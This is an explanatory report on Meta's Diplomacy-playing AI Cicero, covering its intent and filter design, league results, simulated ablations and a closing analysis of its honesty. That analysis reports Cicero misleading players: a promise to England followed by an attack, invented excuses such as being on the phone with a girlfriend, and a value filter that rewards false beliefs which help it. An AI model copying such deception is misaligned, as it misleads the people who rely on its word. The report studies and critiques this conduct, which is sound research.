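The team therefore trained another model, the intent model, to predict orders from conversations. To label a message, they gave the model the conversation only up to that point and added two invented messages, in which each player tells the other, "I've entered those orders." A real recipient might refuse a request such as "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?", but after this artificial agreement the most likely orders are the ones requested in the message. When predicting the recipient's orders, the model received only the messages between the two players, so that it would predict what the recipient would do if coordinating only with the sender.

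Lies remained a problem, because an intent model that learns from broken promises will sometimes predict that the sender is about to break one. Nobody had marked the lies in these records, so the team looked for turns that were likely to provoke an accusation. For each turn, they calculated

$$L = \max_{i,j} \sum_{m \in M} P_{i \to j}(m \mid s_{t+1}, D_t)$$

where $M$ is a set of complaints such as "you lied to me last turn", $D_t$ is the turn's conversation and $s_{t+1}$ is the position after everyone has moved. $P_{i \to j}$ is the probability, according to an earlier version of the language model, that player $i$ would send the complaint to player $j$ at the start of the next turn. They removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores from the intent model's training data. The 5% is a cutoff they chose, not an estimate of how often people lie, and the method probably misses lies that a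 victim would not notice or bother to complain about.

The team labeled 194 messages by hand with the orders each one referred to, then tested the intent model on them. Each row of the table adds one change to the version above it.

| Version of the intent model | Predictions that contain the labeled orders |
|---|---|
| Base model | 77% |
| Training starts from a model of Diplomacy conversations | 87% |
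| Artificial agreement added after the message | 93% |
| Most deceptive-looking turns removed | 97% |

On a test of this size, the last two improvements amount to about 12 and 8 messages. The test also doesn't penalize wrong predictions for units the message never mentions. But 97% is high enough that the language model could learn to rely on the labels.

Removing suspicious turns affected only the intent model. The language model still learned from many messages that were lies, but their labels usually listed the orders the player would have given if the message had been honest. If a player falsely promised to support an attack on Holland, the label would normally include the support. The language model therefore learned to write such a promise when the intent includes the support, which ties Cicero's messages to its plans at the time of writing.

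### Choosing what to propose

During a game, Cicero's part of the intent is the action it currently plans to play. The team chose this to make Cicero as honest and as easy to coordinate with as possible, even though it knew Cicero might tell an enemy where it is about to attack. Cicero might also write poor messages when its plan is hostile, because people rarely announce such plans to the victim, so the language model has few examples to learn from.

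For the recipient's part, Cicero looks for an action that would help Cicero and that the recipient might realistically take. It uses the planner's forecast and another imitation model, which predicts the intent of the next message a person would send in this conversation. An action qualifies if its probability under each is at least a tenth of the most likely action's. Among qualifying actions, Cicero picks the one that gives it the highest expected score, assuming it plays its own planned action.

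Suppose Cicero plays France and plans to attack Holland from Belgium. The numbers here are invented:

| England's possible action | Planner's forecast | Imitation model for intents | Cicero's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the North Sea fleet to Norway | 50% | 40% | 17% |
| Keep the fleet where it is | 29% | 28% | 17% |
| Support the attack on Holland | 20% | 30% | 21% |
| Support the attack and leave London undefended | 1% | 2% | 24% |

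The last action would be best for Cicero, but it falls below the cutoffs of 5% and 4%, so Cicero asks England only to support the attack, even though it predicts England is more likely to go to Norway. England's own interests matter only indirectly, because the planner's forecast gives more weight to actions that are good for England. A request that would badly hurt England therefore usually won't pass the cutoffs. If no action passes both, Cicero uses the one the imitation model rates most likely.

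The intent also covers later turns, up to and including the next one in which units move. The imitation model, not the planner, predicts what people would do in those turns, taking the planned actions for the current turn as given. Brown and colleagues considered this good enough because the later position is so uncertain, and it saved time. So when Cicero tells an ally what it will do next season, the message is based on a prediction of human behavior that no search has checked.

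Wongkamjan and colleagues found that people could seldom talk Cicero into a move. They also found that Cicero's suggestions changed people's plans in 10.9% of its attempts, about half the rate people achieved with one another. The players knew they were facing bots, which may have made them less receptive. Cicero's selection rule may also lower the figure, since it favors moves the recipient may already be planning, and suggesting those doesn't count as a success.

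The developers considered richer intents, which would also specify a tone, focus on particular moves or include a third player's actions. They rejected these because such intents would be harder to label and to plan, and might lead the language model into situations unlike its training data. An intent therefore contains only orders. It can't direct Cicero to ask a question, explain its reasons or share information at a useful moment. Cicero sometimes does all of these things, but only because people do them in similar conversations.

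### How experts rated the messages

The team tested what the added inputs contributed by comparing three versions of the language model in 126 situations from human games. One had only the conversation as input, another also had the position and recent orders, and Cicero's version had the intent as well. Two expert players judged whether each message was consistent with the position, consistent with Cicero's plan, and notably good compared with what an average person would write.

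| Input to the language model | Consistent with the position | Consistent with the plan | High quality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% | 8.02 |
| With the position and past orders | 84% | 83% | 29% | 7.94 |
| With the intent as well | 87% | 93% | 37% | 7.70 |

Both experts co-wrote the Cicero paper. They knew that a program had written all the messages, but not which version had written each one. They also chose situations they found interesting, so the percentages may not hold for routine exchanges. The experts rated unfiltered messages.

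Adding the position to the input mainly prevented factual mistakes, while adding the intent made messages more consistent with the plan. Even the version with only the conversation as input was consistent with the plan 76% of the time, presumably because many messages don't commit the sender to anything. With 126 situations, the rise in high-quality messages from 29% to 37% could be due to chance, but the rise from 21% to 37% is much less likely to be. Nearly two thirds of the messages from Cicero's version still did not stand out as high quality.

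Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the messages people wrote. A value of 8 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words or word pieces. Adding the intent lowered perplexity by 0.24, three times as much as adding the position did. Some improvement was to be expected, because the intent model had read each message to label it, but the result confirms that the language model uses the intent.

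### When to write

The scheduling model, which decides whether Cicero should write to someone, was trained on the gaps between messages in human games. For each of the other six players, it predicts how long a human in Cicero's position would wait before writing to them, or that the human would not write again that turn.

The predicted times were unusable. The records don't include when turns began or ended, and the model often scheduled messages too late for a reply or even after the deadline. The developers therefore used the model only to decide whether to write. If so, Cicero sent the message after 15 seconds, or as soon as it had finished planning and writing if that took longer. In simulated games, this change alone roughly quadrupled the number of messages.

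The scheduling model also doesn't receive Cicero's intent, so it can't detect when a plan depends on another player's help. Because of this, and because average players tend to write too little, the team added two rules. Cicero tries to send every player at least one message on each turn of the first two game years. After that, it writes to a player whenever its initial plan for the turn has one of them supporting or transporting the other's units, or both attacking the same opponent. The second rule applied to at least one player on 65.5% of later turns, but it accounted for less than about 16% of the messages, so Cicero would often have written anyway.

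Cicero leaves a message unanswered only if the scheduling model assigns silence a probability of at least 75%. Decisions made with this cutoff matched human judgments in 92% of 59 test cases, but the team had used the same cases to choose the cutoff.

### Catching nonsense

Cicero sent about 130 messages per game in the online league, and a single absurd one could end an alliance. Mistakes also tend to lead to more mistakes, because the language model imitates the style of its own earlier messages. The team therefore put each draft through a series of filters.

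Sixteen of these are classifiers trained to tell real human messages from damaged ones. The team produced the damaged messages in several ways, each imitating a typical mistake:

- They swapped names, so that "Move to Paris this turn" might become "Move to Picardy this turn".
- They deleted one to three earlier messages from the conversation, which can make a sensible reply look like a non sequitur.
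- They blanked out half of a message and had a weaker model fill the gaps without seeing the position or the conversation. The result usually sounds fluent but is often wrong.
- They used similar methods to produce bad explanations, wrong numbers and misplaced negations, because Cicero's language model often miscounted units by one or two and justified its moves poorly.

A draft fails if any one of the 16 classifiers assigns it a high enough probability of being nonsense. On an evaluation set of 362 expert-labeled messages, the classifiers caught about 80 of the 96 nonsensical ones (83%).

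The classifiers also rejected many good messages. On the 1,448 messages the team used to set the thresholds, they caught 90% of the nonsense but flagged 63% of all messages. Since only 348 of those messages were nonsense, the classifiers must have rejected about 600 of the 1,100 sensible ones. This is tolerable when a program can write another draft. At that rate, it needs an average of 2.7 drafts for each one that passes. In the games against people, the classifiers together rejected 53% of drafts, though no single classifier rejected more than 20%.

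This strict filtering mostly avoided the risk of letting through only empty messages such as "ok". In the team's test set, it shortened the median message by 7.3%, and by only 1.7% among messages of at least 30 characters.

Simpler rules handle other problems. Cicero may not repeat a message word for word within a turn, or open a conversation with a message shorter than 20 characters. A list of about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet", blocks messages about a personal life or technical problems that Cicero doesn't have. Ordinary filters for offensive language don't work in Diplomacy, where a message like "Let's attack France" is acceptable, so the team compiled its own list, partly by prompting the language model to complete insults. In a sample of 1,330 drafts, the rule against short messages rejected 10% and the rule against offensive language rejected 0.3%.

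Cicero still sent some contradictory messages. In an example published by Meta AI, Cicero played Austria and asked Italy about moving an army to Venice, then said it was "not a fan" of that move. Italy, played by one of the developers, pointed out that the move had been Cicero's own suggestion.

### Checking messages against the plan

The language model sometimes writes a message that conflicts with its intent. To catch this, another filter uses a model that predicts orders from conversations. The filter compares the predicted probability of Cicero's planned action before and after adding the draft to the conversation, and rejects the draft if the probability falls by more than 0.005. If Cicero plans to attack Holland and the draft promises to stay in Belgium, the predicted probability of the attack falls and the filter rejects the draft.

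Experts had found only 20 such conflicts among 1,013 messages from an early version of Cicero. The filter caught 13 of them (65%) and also rejected about 240 of the other messages (24%). With so few cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. The team had also set the threshold on these same messages, so the result may somewhat overstate the filter's accuracy. An expert who reviewed five games between copies of Cicero found that most of the rejected messages did not clearly contradict the plan. The expert still considered them bad or "generic waffle" and thought the conversations were better without them.

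### Holding back costly messages

A message can match the plan perfectly and still be a mistake, because it may warn the victim of an attack. The value filter addresses this by estimating what each draft would do to Cicero's expected score. Cicero writes eight drafts, adds each one to the conversation in turn, and runs the search with the recipient again to forecast their response. The value of draft $m$ is

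$$V(m) = \sum_{a_j} \pi_j(a_j \mid D, m)\; u_i(a_i^*, a_j)$$

where $a_i^*$ is Cicero's planned action, $D$ is the conversation so far, and $\pi_j$ is the forecast for the recipient once they have read the draft.

Suppose Cicero's attack on Germany is worth 22% of the final score if Germany leaves Holland weak and 17% if Germany defends it. After a harmless message, Germany defends half the time, so the attack is worth 19.5%. If a draft message that mentions the attack raises the chance that Germany defends to 90%, the attack is worth 17.5%.

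The filter acts only when the best and worst of the eight drafts differ by at least 0.7 percentage points or by a factor of 1.1, which the team expected to happen about 15% of the time. It then discards the worst three drafts, and Cicero chooses at random among the rest, because always sending the best one would have relied too heavily on small differences between uncertain estimates and restricted what Cicero could talk about. In a test with 127 situations, experts who had a preference chose the message the filter accepted over the one it rejected 62% of the time.

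*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an account by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero. According to Zijlstra, when Cicero planned something a player would dislike, such as an attack, its drafts were honest about the plan, the value filter rejected all of them, and Cicero sent nothing. The rule in the supplement always keeps five of the eight drafts, so it can't produce this result alone. The other filters may have removed those five, or the program may have applied a stricter rule than the supplement describes.

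Zijlstra adds that on the next turn, Cicero would often open with something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time". He presumes it learned this from people, who often say so after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well as long as Cicero didn't use it repeatedly on the same player. It was untrue, but the filters were poorly suited to stopping it because such a message doesn't conflict with any planned order, might well raise Cicero's expected score, and looks exactly like something a person would write.

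## How well Cicero played, and what each part contributed

Cicero's main test was an online league on webDiplomacy.net, where it played 40 full-press games between August 19 and October 13, 2022. Nobody told the other players that one of their opponents was a program. The league measured how well the whole system did against people, but the evidence about its parts comes almost entirely from simulated games between programs.

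### Forty games in a league

The league played "blitz" Diplomacy, with five minutes of negotiation per turn, so a game took less than two hours. Over 72 hours of play, Cicero sent 5,277 messages to 82 opponents. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' average of 12.4%.

The comparison with the opponents' average is correct but flattering. Scores in a game add up to 100%, so if Cicero averages 25.8%, its six opponents must average (100 − 25.8)/6, or 12.4%. Every point Cicero gains lowers their average, and any player who scores more than 25% automatically has more than double the average of the others. A fairer comparison is with an equal share of 14.3%, and Cicero scored 1.8 times that.

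Diplomacy scores vary widely from game to game, so 40 games is a small sample. Based on the spread of scores in the team's simulated games, the standard error is probably between 4 and 4.5 percentage points. Cicero's long-run average against these opponents could therefore plausibly be from 17% to 34%. This is enough to conclude that Cicero was better than the average participant, but not that it was twice as good.

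Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. These rankings count only games that included Cicero. In the scores Brown and colleagues published, nine people had a higher average than Cicero, but six of them played only once. Only one of the nine played at least five games, averaging 35.1% over 11 games. That player's lead over Cicero is only about one standard error, so it doesn't show which was stronger.

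Cicero won a tournament with 21 participants, which made up eight of the 40 games. Participants could play up to six games, and their rank depended on the average of their best three. With scores this variable, someone who plays six games and keeps the best three can expect an average nearly 20 points higher than an equally good player who plays only three. Only six participants played five or more games. The tournament win therefore adds little to the evidence from the league as a whole.

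### Who the opponents were

When a reader asked how the team had found Cicero's opponents, MetaAI_Official replied that members of the online Diplomacy community had designed the league, and that it included both new players and experienced ones who had done well in other tournaments. Someone who had played Cicero three times and beaten it twice also answered, saying they had seen a wide range of skill but nobody whom Diplomacy players would consider a top player. They added that some participants who had helped with design and playtesting were "pretty good".

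The published scores offer rough evidence that Cicero did more than collect points from beginners. The 18 people who played at least five games with Cicero averaged 14.4% in those games, while the 64 who played fewer averaged 10.0%. Cicero scored about 11 percentage points more than the regular players. It probably gained more from the occasional players, although some of the gap between the two groups could be luck.

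The regulars' skill is harder to judge because blitz was a new and unusual format. The result is good evidence that Cicero was stronger than most people in a mixed online league, but it doesn't show how it would do against world champions.

According to MetaAI_Official, a team member called Markus was also instrumental in organizing the event, both in getting people to play many games and in keeping a good balance among them. A commenter in the forum discussion *Meta AI announces Cicero* said Cicero had won a tournament called BlitzCon under the name Franz Broseph. This is probably the eight-game tournament. Its host was "Captain Meme", the online name of Markus Zijlstra, as Hood (2022) mentions in a post about his videos. His role gave the team some influence over who took part, but not over how they played.

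### Short turns and hidden identities

Five minutes is very little time for a person to talk to six others and work out a set of orders. The blog post *On the Diplomacy AI* argues that this gave Cicero a large advantage, because people are bad at Diplomacy tactics even without a clock and the time limit hardly affected the program. The claim about the time limit is somewhat overstated, since Cicero had to take shortcuts in its planning to keep up. But it could work on all six conversations at once, while a person had to deal with them in turn.

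Short turns also limit how much anyone can say. Each game had 16 turns with negotiation, and Cicero sent about eight messages per turn, or between one and two to each opponent. That is enough to propose and agree on a move, but it leaves little room for the long strategy discussions players have when a turn lasts a day. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that longer formats would be harder because players negotiate in more detail. They also suspect that the time pressure helped hide Cicero's mistakes. *On the Diplomacy AI* predicts that Cicero would do worse relative to people if the turns were longer.

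Anonymity may have helped too. Cicero usually pursues its own score even after an ally has betrayed it, whereas many people would retaliate. Opponents who knew this could betray it with little fear of retaliation. But players in the league could not see one another's usernames, so they could not learn Cicero's habits from one game to the next. Only one player is known to have said, in a chat after a game, that they suspected one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot.

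The team didn't announce the program because it wanted to know whether Cicero could pass as a person, and it expected players to treat a known program differently. In its earlier no-press experiments, several participants had said they tried to identify the program to attack it. The league score therefore reflects how Cicero did when people thought it was human. There is some evidence that its strength did not depend on being mistaken for a person. Cicero won 20 of 24 games in the later study by Wongkamjan and colleagues, where turns lasted ten minutes and players knew about the bots, though copies of Cicero filled more than half the seats.

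### Taking Cicero apart in simulated games

The league can't show which parts of Cicero earned its score, because only the complete system played. MetaAI_Official wrote that the team never tested a silent agent with human players, or an agent whose language model received no intents. The team thought that such agents would frustrate players, making them unlikely to cooperate, and that players would quickly recognize the agents as programs.

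Brown and colleagues tested Cicero's parts in games against other programs. In each pairing, one agent played against six copies of another in simulated blitz games that ended in the game year 1908. The single agent played 40 games as each of the seven powers, or 280 in total, so no agent benefited from drawing the easier powers more often.

The six opponents were either copies of Cicero or imitation agents, which read and write messages but never check whether a move is good.

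In the league, Cicero used the short fixed delay that roughly quadruples the number of messages it sends. The team turned off this "talkative" setting for most of the simulated games to make the comparison with the imitation agent fairer.

| The single agent | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |
| Imitation agent, silent | 1.1% | not run |
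| Imitation agent, talkative | 23.6% | 4.8% |
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero with a value function trained on human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| Cicero, silent | 13.7% | not run |
| Cicero, silent and ignoring messages | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Cicero without nonsense filters | 35.8% | not run |
| Cicero without intents or any filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Cicero, talkative | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Cicero, talkative, without intents or any filters | 52.0% | not run |
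| Diplodocus-High | 11.3% | not run |

An agent playing against six copies of itself must average 14.3% by symmetry. The other scores have standard errors between 0.3 and 1.9 points.

### What planning added

Planning more than doubled Cicero's score. One Cicero playing against six imitation agents scored 32.0%, while a seventh imitation agent would have scored 14.3%, an equal share. In the opposite test, one imitation agent playing against six Ciceros scored 4.5%. Planning also made a large difference for agents that could not send messages. Against six imitation agents that could, a silent imitation agent scored 1.1% and a silent Cicero scored 13.7%.

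To measure what self-play contributed, the team removed the models trained with it and gave the planner a value function learned only from human games. The score against imitation agents fell from 32.0% to 25.8%. (Cicero's score in the league was also 25.8%, by coincidence.) The weaker version still scored 11.5 percentage points more than an imitation agent, so about two thirds of the improvement over imitation came without self-play.

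Self-play accounts for a larger share of the improvement against six Ciceros. Replacing the imitation agent with a planner that uses the human-trained value function raises the score from 4.5% to 8.2%, and adding the self-play models raises it to 14.3%, so self-play contributes more than half of the gain. This may be because imitation agents blunder so often that a planner can exploit them with even a rough estimate of what positions are worth. Opponents that plan leave fewer easy gains, so a planner needs better estimates to do well against them.

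### What silence cost

When Cicero sent no messages, it scored 13.7% against six imitation agents, slightly less than an equal share, although it still read their messages and planned as well as before. When it also ignored their messages, it scored 10.8%. Diplodocus-High, which had ranked first in a tournament of no-press games with people, scored 11.3%. All three chose moves far better than their opponents did, but none scored above an equal share.

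The imitation agents have learned from human games that a player who sends no messages is rarely an ally. They support one another and attack the silent player, whose tactical skill can't fully make up for facing six opponents who cooperate. The effect is strongest for the imitation agent, whose score drops from 14.3% to 1.1% when it sends no messages.

An agent that neither wrote nor read messages scored 10.5% against six Ciceros, about four points less than a normal Cicero. Against imitation agents, the same change lowered the score by 21 points. Cicero's forecasts depend partly on what the other player stands to gain, so a lack of friendly messages affects them less.

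No one knows how people in the league would have treated a silent player. Their behavior would probably have fallen somewhere between that of the two populations. A person would be suspicious of a neighbor who never replies, but would also notice when that neighbor's interests matched their own.

### Counting messages instead of reading them

Brown and colleagues warn against attributing the 18-point difference between 32.0% and 13.7% to Cicero's skill at conversation, because scores against imitation agents depend almost entirely on the number of messages rather than their content.

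The talkative setting raised Cicero's score from 32.0% to 50.4% without changing its planner. It also raised the score of the imitation agent, which does no planning, from 14.3% to 23.6%. The imitation agents treated a talkative opponent as a friend, even when that opponent was taking their supply centers.

The talkative setting did not clearly help against six Ciceros. It raised Cicero's score by 1.4 points and the imitation agent's by 0.3, both small enough to be chance. Wongkamjan and colleagues later found that communication also made little difference in games among copies of Cicero. Playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 supply centers, while the best kind of communication was worth only 0.2 more than random messages.

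The version of Cicero that sends messages played in the league against people and scored 25.8%, about half of what it scored against six imitation agents. Imitation agents can predict a human player's next move quite well and still be poor substitutes for people over a whole game, because a person who has lost two centers to a friendly neighbor stops believing that neighbor's messages.

The tests of intents and filters have the same problem. Cicero scored 35.8% without its nonsense filters and 35.5% without intents or any filters, compared with 32.0% for the full system. These gains could be due to chance, since the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2.5 points. They could also be real, because a program that discards fewer drafts sends more messages. Either way, the tests show no sign that intents or filters helped.

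The experts, by contrast, had rated messages written with intents as better and more consistent with Cicero's plans. That improvement would not have affected the imitation agents if they mostly responded to the number of messages. But the version without intents or filters did just as well against six Ciceros, scoring 14.5%, and those opponents were not easily won over by extra messages. Cicero may respond too little to messages in general for their quality to matter. An effect of one or two points would also have been hard to detect, with a standard error of 1.1.

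The case for intents and filters therefore rests on expert opinion and on a reasonable guess about how people react. A human ally may stop cooperating for the rest of the game if Cicero proposes an impossible move or makes a promise that its next orders contradict. Neither kind of simulated opponent reproduces this reaction well.

The comparison between value functions is more trustworthy because both versions of Cicero used the same language model and the same rules for when to write, so they probably sent similar numbers of messages. The self-play version won by about six points against both kinds of opponent. The advantage of planning over imitation is also well supported, because it appears in games between silent agents and in games among six Ciceros, where extra messages hardly matter.

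### How much Cicero worked with people

The orders from the league games give some direct evidence about cooperation with people. The coordination counts given earlier belong to a fuller comparison by Brown and colleagues, which also covers how much support each set of orders offered and how often support decided an outcome. The averages per game were:

| Source of the orders | Supports given to other players | Supports given or received that decided an outcome | Coordinated support moves |
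|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero, after the talks | 6.9 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Cicero, before the talks | 5.8 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Diplodocus-High | 7.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| The human players | 6.9 | 1.7 | 3.5 |

The last column includes support that the agent received as well as support it gave.

Diplodocus-High would have offered the most supports, but the smallest share of them would have matched the other player's moves, because it had to guess those moves from the board. Cicero gave fewer supports but coordinated more often, even with the orders it had planned before receiving any messages that turn. Those orders could still draw on conversations from previous turns.

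The difference between 2.1 and 2.6 probably understates what talking achieved, because it reflects only how conversation changed Cicero's orders, not how it changed the other players' orders. Suppose Cicero already plans to attack Holland, asks England for support and gets it. Cicero's orders from before and after the talks both include the attack, and both are compared with England's real orders. The support therefore counts as coordinated even for the plan made before the talks, although England might never have given it without being asked.

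Even so, Cicero coordinated less than the human players. Its opponents almost never eliminated it early, so a lack of turns can't explain the difference. The gap is smaller for support that decided an outcome, at 1.5 for Cicero and 1.7 for the humans. This suggests that some of the cooperation Cicero missed would not have changed much.

Cicero scored about twice as much as the average opponent with roughly a quarter less coordination, so it can't have won by getting more help than the human players did. It probably won because it chose better moves, both alone and with the help it had, and talked enough to avoid being attacked by everyone, as a silent player would be. This fits the simulated games, where planning helped against every kind of opponent, and the argument in *On the Diplomacy AI* that people's tactics are weak.

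A commenter in the *Meta AI announces Cicero* discussion wondered how the best no-press program would do with "a very mediocre chat capability added". The simulated games suggest that it would do much better than it did without messages, at least against opponents who respond to friendly messages whatever they contain. Against people it might do worse than Cicero, because its moves would often conflict with what it had just agreed to. The team did not run games in which people faced both programs, which would be needed to separate the benefit of good messages from the benefit of sending any messages at all.

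## Whether Cicero was honest

Anyone who coordinated with Cicero had to trust what it said, in a game where lying is allowed and common. Brown and colleagues concluded that they had kept its messages "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They did not report how often Cicero kept its promises in the league, so the evidence for their claim is mainly how they built the program.

### What the design can support

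When Cicero writes about the current turn, its language model receives the move Cicero plans at that moment. Mike Lewis, one of the developers, wrote on Twitter in 2022 that Cicero was designed to "never intentionally backstab" and that "all its messages correspond to actions it currently plans to take". In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) quote the first phrase and say it is not true. They point out that an honest commitment requires the speaker to mean it when making it and then keep it.

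Lewis's second phrase means only that Cicero intended to keep its promises when it made them, not that it kept them. MetaAI_Official had already acknowledged this on Reddit in December 2022, writing that Cicero might discuss a move with a player and then change its mind, but that it "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents".

A player can mislead others in at least five ways, and each depends on a different part of the system:

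| Way of misleading | What allows it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a false plan | The language model sometimes contradicts its intent | Training with intents, and the filter that checks messages against the plan |
| Dropping a promise after replanning | The planner computes a new plan after every message | The planner's mild preference for what a person would do |
| Withholding a plan | The value filter discards messages that would cost Cicero points | Nothing requires Cicero to reveal a plan, though the language model may mention it |
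| Inventing personal facts | The language model imitates people, who have lives outside the game | A list of about 100 blocked words and phrases |
| Not disclosing that it is a program | Meta's team decided not to tell the players | The team told them after the experiment |

The filter test described earlier allows a rough estimate of how often Cicero sent messages that contradicted its own plan. The seven contradictions that the filter missed would have made up about 0.9% of the messages that passed. At that rate, Cicero would have sent about one such message per league game. Seven messages are too few for a precise figure, and the final version may have done better or worse.

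Many lies in Diplomacy are not about moves. In 2020, Denis Peskov and colleagues published twelve games in which people had marked their own messages as true or false. The players marked 842 of 17,289 messages (4.9%) as lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues later sorted these lies and found that only 286 concerned moves. Some of the rest were false excuses or pretended loyalty, and more than half fit none of the named categories.

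Because an intent contains only orders, the design gives some assurance that Cicero is honest about its moves for this turn, but none that it is honest in its claims of friendship or about what a third player is doing or planning. It also gives little assurance about next year's moves, which the planner doesn't choose.

### The promise to defend England

Park and colleagues went through transcripts of Cicero's games with people and found what they call numerous examples of deception. The most serious comes from a game that Cicero won as France. According to Park and colleagues, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to help England against any invasion there. When England seemed reassured, Cicero told Germany that the attack could begin.

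Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that Cicero didn't just change its mind, because it had planned the betrayal with Germany before it allied with England.

The messages do show that Cicero misled England. They don't show which move it planned when it wrote to England, and there are several ways the exchange could have come about:

- The plan may have changed twice. Cicero doesn't store an agreement as a goal, so it could have planned an attack when writing to Germany, planned to leave England alone a minute later, and then returned to the attack.
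- The attack may have been meant for a later turn. In that case the talk with Germany reflected what the imitation model expected people to do, and the planner had not chosen anything yet.
- The promise to England may have contradicted the planned attack and slipped past the filter.

In the last case Cicero stated a false plan, which the design was supposed to prevent. In the others the promise could have been accurate when Cicero wrote it. It is somewhat strained to suppose that Cicero changed its plan twice in such a convenient order, but the order of the messages can't rule this out. Checking the intent behind each message could, and such a check is feasible because Wongkamjan and colleagues logged Cicero's intents in their own games with people.

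The value filter does favor messages like the one to England, because it scores each draft by how the recipient is likely to react. Brown and colleagues write that in this calculation "messages affect outcomes only through beliefs". If Cicero plans to attack the North Sea, a draft that calms England scores higher than one that puts England on guard. The filter only removes bad drafts, and a different check should reject a promise that conflicts with the planned attack, but the value filter itself counts a false belief that helps Cicero as much as a true one.

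### How an honest promise can end in an attack

In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep units out of an area between them and soon after proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, which Haydn Belfield described on Twitter and Park and colleagues cite, Cicero played Austria and broke a nonaggression agreement with the person playing Russia by attacking. Park and colleagues call such cases betrayal. They can be explained simply by Cicero's planner, without assuming that Cicero said anything false.

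Suppose Cicero plays France and, to use invented numbers, an attack on London is worth 24% of the final score if England leaves London undefended and 16% if England defends it. Peace is worth 20% either way. At first England seems only 30% likely to leave London undefended, so an attack is worth 18.4% on average. Cicero therefore plans peace, and is honest when it offers England a truce.

England accepts and mentions that its fleet is going north. The forecast chance that London will be open rises to 80%, which makes an attack worth 22.4%. The truce also makes a person less likely to attack next. If the anchor policy now gives peace a probability of 90% and the attack 2%, Cicero needs a gain of about 1.1 points before it prefers the attack. It expects a gain of 2.4 points, so it attacks.

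No step in this sequence aims to fool England, but the result for England is the same as if Cicero had lied deliberately. The attack works only because England believed the promise, and the planner's forecast that London would be open depended on that belief. No rule requires Cicero to tell England that the plan has changed, and the value filter might well remove a draft that hinted at the change, because sending it would lower Cicero's expected score.

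A truce meant to last for years has to survive this comparison every turn. If each turn had a 10% chance of making an attack attractive enough, the truce would have a 43% chance of lasting eight turns. A person may treat having made a promise as a reason to keep it, but a promise affects Cicero's choice only by changing what the imitation model predicts people will do. That change can outweigh a small gain from attacking, but not a larger one.

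The same example shows a limit of detecting lies with a value function. In symbols, the "edge" that Wongkamjan and colleagues calculate for a sender $j$ and a recipient $i$ is

$$U_{\text{edge}} = u_j(\hat a_i, a_j) - u_j(a_i, a_j)$$

where $\hat a_i$ is the action the sender asks for, $a_i$ is what the recipient would otherwise do, and $a_j$ is the sender's alternative plan. If England would otherwise have defended London, its decision to trust France makes the attack worth eight points more to Cicero. A detector would rightly treat that as a warning sign, although Cicero planned to keep the truce when it offered it. The calculation identifies promises that are profitable to break. It can't establish whether the sender already meant to break them, and so it can't settle the dispute about the North Sea either.

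### Explanations, excuses and a girlfriend

After the attack on Russia, the other player asked Cicero why. Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to take some easy gains in Turkey and then stab Austria. That might be close to the truth, since the planner forecasts each neighbor's moves. But the language model receives only planned orders, not the forecast or the expected scores behind them. It wrote what a person might say after such an attack, and no part of the system compared the explanation with the planner's calculation.

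In a clearer case, Cicero said something false that a change of plan cannot explain. Emily Dinan, another developer, posted on Twitter that Cicero's servers had gone down for ten minutes during a game. When a player asked where France had been, Cicero, which was playing France, replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

The list of blocked phrases should have prevented such inventions. But Brown and colleagues had compiled it from mistakes in games between copies of Cicero, and evidently nothing on it matched this excuse.

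Park and colleagues suggest that the lie may have helped Cicero by making it seem human and therefore more trustworthy. It may have, but there is little reason to think Cicero chose it for that purpose, so the lie is weaker evidence of strategy than the other examples in the dispute, even though it is the clearest falsehood. The value filter acts only when drafts differ noticeably in their predicted effect on the next orders, and an excuse for being away would rarely make that much difference. The language model had learned to write like people who play online games, who often give an excuse when they come back after vanishing.

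The excuse was believable because the player didn't know that France was a program. The website webDiplomacy tells its users that it takes part in AI research and that some game modes include AI players. Meta's team did not tell the people in these games that an AI was playing, because it wanted a blind test. Afterwards it informed all participants, asked for their consent before publishing their conversations, and gave them a way to contact the researchers.

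People, not the program, decided on this omission, and it affected every message Cicero exchanged with its 82 opponents. Brown and colleagues themselves list required disclosure of bots in commerce and politics among the safeguards that deserve more research before anyone deploys such technology. Park and colleagues want laws that require companies to clearly distinguish AI systems and their output from human employees and their work.

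### Twenty-four games with people who knew

Individual cases can't show how often Cicero misled people. The best evidence comes from 24 games that Wongkamjan and colleagues reported in 2024. Each game had two to four people, recruited from Diplomacy forums and paid at least $70, and copies of Cicero took the remaining seats. Across all the games, people held 69 seats and Cicero held 99. The researchers told the players beforehand that there would be bots, but not which powers the bots would play.

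Players labelled every message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and marked any message they received that they thought was a lie. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as suspected lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. In a survey with 42 responses, 45% agreed that human players had communicated transparently, and 17% said the same of the AI players.

These suspicions are poor evidence of lying. Human players marked 45 of their messages to one another as lies, and recipients suspected five of those. Recipients suspected 162 human messages in total, so about 97% of their suspicions were wrong by the senders' own account. If they had picked the same number of messages at random, they would have caught about three of the 45 lies. Players may have distrusted Cicero because they thought it was a bot, or because its messages sounded odd.

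Cicero couldn't label its own messages, so the researchers compared its broken commitments with people's instead. Software translated each message into a formal notation of its meaning, extracted any move the sender had promised, and checked whether the sender's final orders included it.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Apparent broken commitments | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
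| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
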